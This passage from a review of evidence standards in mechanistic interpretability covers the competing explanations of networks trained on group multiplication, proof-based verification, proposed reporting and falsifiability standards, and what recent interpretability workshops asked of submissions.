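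Joshi and colleagues make a similar point about refusal. If changing the activations causes refusals, this shows that intervening at that point changes refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that this is the model's refusal mechanism, or that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks. They see the same gap in circuit research. Ablating a circuit shows that the model behaves differently on certain prompts without it, but people usually want to know whether that circuit is the main cause of the behaviour.

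### Two explanations of the same network

Researchers can disagree about what they have found even when they aim to explain a mechanism rather than promote a tool. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda studied small networks that combine the elements of a mathematical group. One such group is the 120 possible shuffles of five objects. Given two shuffles, the network has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

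Mathematicians can represent each shuffle *a* by a matrix ρ(*a*), so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c* by

tr(ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*)ρ(*c*⁻¹))

Here *c*⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes *c*, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when *c* is the right answer. They reported that ablations confirmed this account.

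Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, copied the setup for shuffles of five and six objects and reached a different conclusion. Suppose one shuffle moves item 1 to place *k*, and the next moves whatever is in place *m* to place 5. Together they move item 1 to place 5 only if *k* = *m*. A typical neuron in their account computes

*f*(*k*) − *f*(*m*)

where *f* gives the five places the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The result is zero only when *k* = *m*. The network then sets negative results to zero, so an active neuron means that item 1 has definitely not ended up in place 5. By combining many such neurons, the network can rule out every wrong answer. (The shuffles that put a given item in a given place form what mathematicians call a coset.)

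Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Flipping the sign of both terms left accuracy at 100%, as expected if all that matters is whether they cancel. Flipping only one reduced accuracy to zero. They also replaced the step that sets negative numbers to zero with one that makes them positive, so that a neuron would be active whenever *k* and *m* differ. The networks' error fell, even though they had never trained with this change. They say the matrix account doesn't predict this drop.

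They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the trivial case where each matrix is a single number, 1 or −1. They also argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts. For example, the networks' outputs correlated with the matrix formula, but so would the outputs of a network that counted shared cosets.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described individual neurons correctly but neither had explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices rearrange a small fixed set of vectors, and the network needs at least one neuron for every pair of vectors. This explains why networks in the earlier results learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another of the same size. The common kind needs only 5 vectors, and so 25 neurons,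 while the rarer one needs 10 vectors and 100 neurons.

To test an explanation, Wu and colleagues tried to turn it into a proof of the network's accuracy:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate how far the right answer leads the best wrong answer in the idealised version.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

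Suppose the right answer leads by 5 points and the real network can reduce that lead by at most 3. The real network must then get that input right. The share of such inputs is a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The proof also has to be faster than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles, which would give the exact accuracy without any explanation.

On 100 networks, checking every pair took an average of 2.20 seconds. The proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. It gave no guarantee for most of the others, and a proof based on the coset explanation gave none for any network.

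Wu and colleagues also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network they knew the coset explanation could not fit, and the results went in the same direction as before. Interventions like these can therefore give strong evidence against an explanation when they fail, but weaker evidence for it when they succeed.

A proof that gives a good guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a failed proof may only mean that its writer made too many pessimistic assumptions. Wu and colleagues accept that this may have happened with the coset explanation, which they had to translate into a proof themselves. When their own explanation failed, they could often find a reason in the network, such as missing pairs of vectors. The proofs therefore helped them find networks they didn't understand, even though all the networks fit the earlier teams' descriptions of individual neurons.

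The disagreement is discouraging because it arose under favorable conditions that language models don't offer. The networks had one hidden layer, mathematicians understand the task thoroughly, and the researchers could test every possible input.

### Proposed standards

Sharkey and colleagues, whose review appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, think researchers in the field too often present hypotheses as conclusions. Papers also tend to show only the final explanation, without the cycle of guesses and failed tests that produced it. Their advice on testing an explanation includes both ground-truth validation and downstream-task evaluation, along with three other kinds of test:

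- Predict when a component will be active, or what will happen when someone changes it.
- Explain the model's unusual mistakes, or use the explanation to design an input that fools it.
- Replace part of the network with a handmade version and check that the network still works. Researchers have done this with the parts of an image classifier that detect curves.

They also advise describing a component with more than one method and revising the hypothesis if the descriptions disagree.

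Sharkey and colleagues treat a fair comparison on a real task as the highest standard for an interpretability tool. That's reasonable for a claim about usefulness, but the imaginary refusal feature would meet this standard even though its explanation is false. For a claim about a mechanism, using the explanation to design an input that fools the model may be a better test, since an input based on a false explanation should usually fail.

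Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. A falsifiable claim is one that a targeted experiment could prove wrong. They think many current claims about features don't meet this standard because changing the feature affects several behaviours at once, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as changing an unrelated feature. Researchers can then always blame a surprising result on one of these problems instead of giving up the claim.

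They use "reproducible" to mean that an explanation holds on different kinds of input, as well as that the same experiment gives the same result. In their hypothetical example, a model translates "the doctor" into Spanish as the masculine "el doctor", and researchers find a neuron that causes this. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron could represent either doctors or men. If it represents doctors, the model treats doctors as male by default, but if it represents men, the model may just be marking a gender given elsewhere in the text. Repeating the experiment on the same data can't distinguish these cases, but testing a few sentences about female doctors or male nurses might.

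A predictive claim identifies inputs the model will fail on, before anyone has seen it fail on them. This is the hardest of the three to get right by chance, especially if the researchers publish the prediction before running the test.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, begin with the dispute over shuffles. Both original papers had passed peer review, and only a third paper showed that each was partly right. They conclude that reviewing should continue after publication. They propose a platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and small negative results at any time. Much of this material already exists, but it is in forum threads, chat servers and private messages where few people will find it. The platform would also record which experiments and earlier claims each new claim depends on, so that when one failed, people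 could see what else was in doubt.

They hope that experts will turn recurring lessons into guidelines. Their first suggestions include reporting unfavourable cases, running a method on random baselines, and repeating swapping experiments with several kinds of altered prompt, because the choice of prompt can change which components seem important. They cite a similar standard in biology, which sets out the minimum that researchers must report about certain genetic experiments.

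A list of this kind wouldn't have prevented the dispute over shuffles. One guideline Lan and colleagues suggest is to test claims with ablations or other interventions, and both teams had done that. A third team helped by taking both explanations seriously and looking for a test that could distinguish them, which is closer to continuous reviewing than to a checklist. Lan and colleagues propose revisable minimum requirements, not a checklist that decides whether a study is correct, and they warn against relying on an auditing system before it has been tried out.

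### Who gets credit for a stricter test?

Higher standards can make good work look bad, a concern Gao raises in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. In the papers on shuffles, for example, Stander and colleagues removed the neurons that didn't fit their explanation, and accuracy stayed the same in 126 of 128 networks. Wu and colleagues could guarantee high accuracy for only about half of their networks. A reader comparing these figures might think the earlier explanation was better, though the later one had passed a much harder test.

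Gao's remedy of giving more credit for rigour is appealing but hard to bring about. Wu and colleagues took a more specific step and put the older explanation through the new test as well. It scored zero, which made their own partial success look much better. Reviewers could ask for this comparison whenever a paper introduces a stricter measure. It takes extra work, though, and the researchers running it have an interest in seeing the older explanation fail, so it would help if the people who proposed that explanation could suggest how to test it.

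A standard can also be too demanding. If every new method had to beat the best baseline, many would never be developed further. A method that performs worse than the baseline now may beat it after a few improvements, but other researchers can't improve a method they've never heard of. Researchers would also have more reason to look for an unusual task or a weak baseline.

Applied literally, the rule would exclude some of the most informative work, such as Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that SAE probes didn't improve on ordinary ones. Suppose 20 groups each test a useless method, and each has a 5% chance of seeming to beat the baseline by luck. On average, one of them will. If only successes can be published, readers will see that one and none of the 19 failures.

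Sharkey and colleagues still have a good reason to insist on competition. If researchers only have to show that a method is somewhat useful, they may develop methods that work on easy problems and fail on hard ones.

Most of this conflict goes away if reviewers require a comparison only from papers that claim usefulness, and don't require the method to come out ahead. A paper about an early method could report that the method did worse than a simple probe and explain why it might still be worth developing. A paper about a mechanism could leave the comparison out, as long as its title and abstract didn't suggest that the finding was useful. The requirement would still burden people who have a new idea and no obvious task to try it on, but they could present it as only an idea.

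### What workshops and conferences ask for

Organisers of interpretability workshops have mostly invited a broad range of work. The ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop welcomed "rigorous negative results", along with software, tutorials and position papers. The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at NeurIPS invited any submission that argued convincingly for why it furthered the field, meaning that it helped people use a network's internal states to understand it. In August, they added that they took "an expansive view" of what could count. All three kinds of claim could meet that criterion, but authors had to explain why their claim mattered.

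The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's announcement, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, invited new methods, applications, evaluations and theory. The workshop was open to work at any stage, including unpublished papers and papers under review elsewhere. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, the organisers Lee and Arcuschin Moreno say they designed the programme to encourage debate between the pragmatic and ambitious approaches.

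BlackboxNLP's 2026 *Call for Papers* is more specific about evidence. The workshop, which covers the analysis of language models, introduced a special track for papers that reproduce established interpretability results. The organisers acknowledge that such work is usually hard to publish. They encourage authors to use controls such as random baselines, report effect sizes, and test whether the effect appears with other datasets and models. These requests apply to reproductions, but there is at least as much reason to follow them when reporting new results.

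NeurIPS also has a track for reproducibility in machine learning generally, which accepts confirmations, partial replications and failures to reproduce a result. Authors present these papers at the conference, but the papers go through *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* and don't appear in the NeurIPS proceedings. Someone who looks up an original result in the proceedings may never see a failed replication of it, unless a system like the one Lan and colleagues propose links the two papers.
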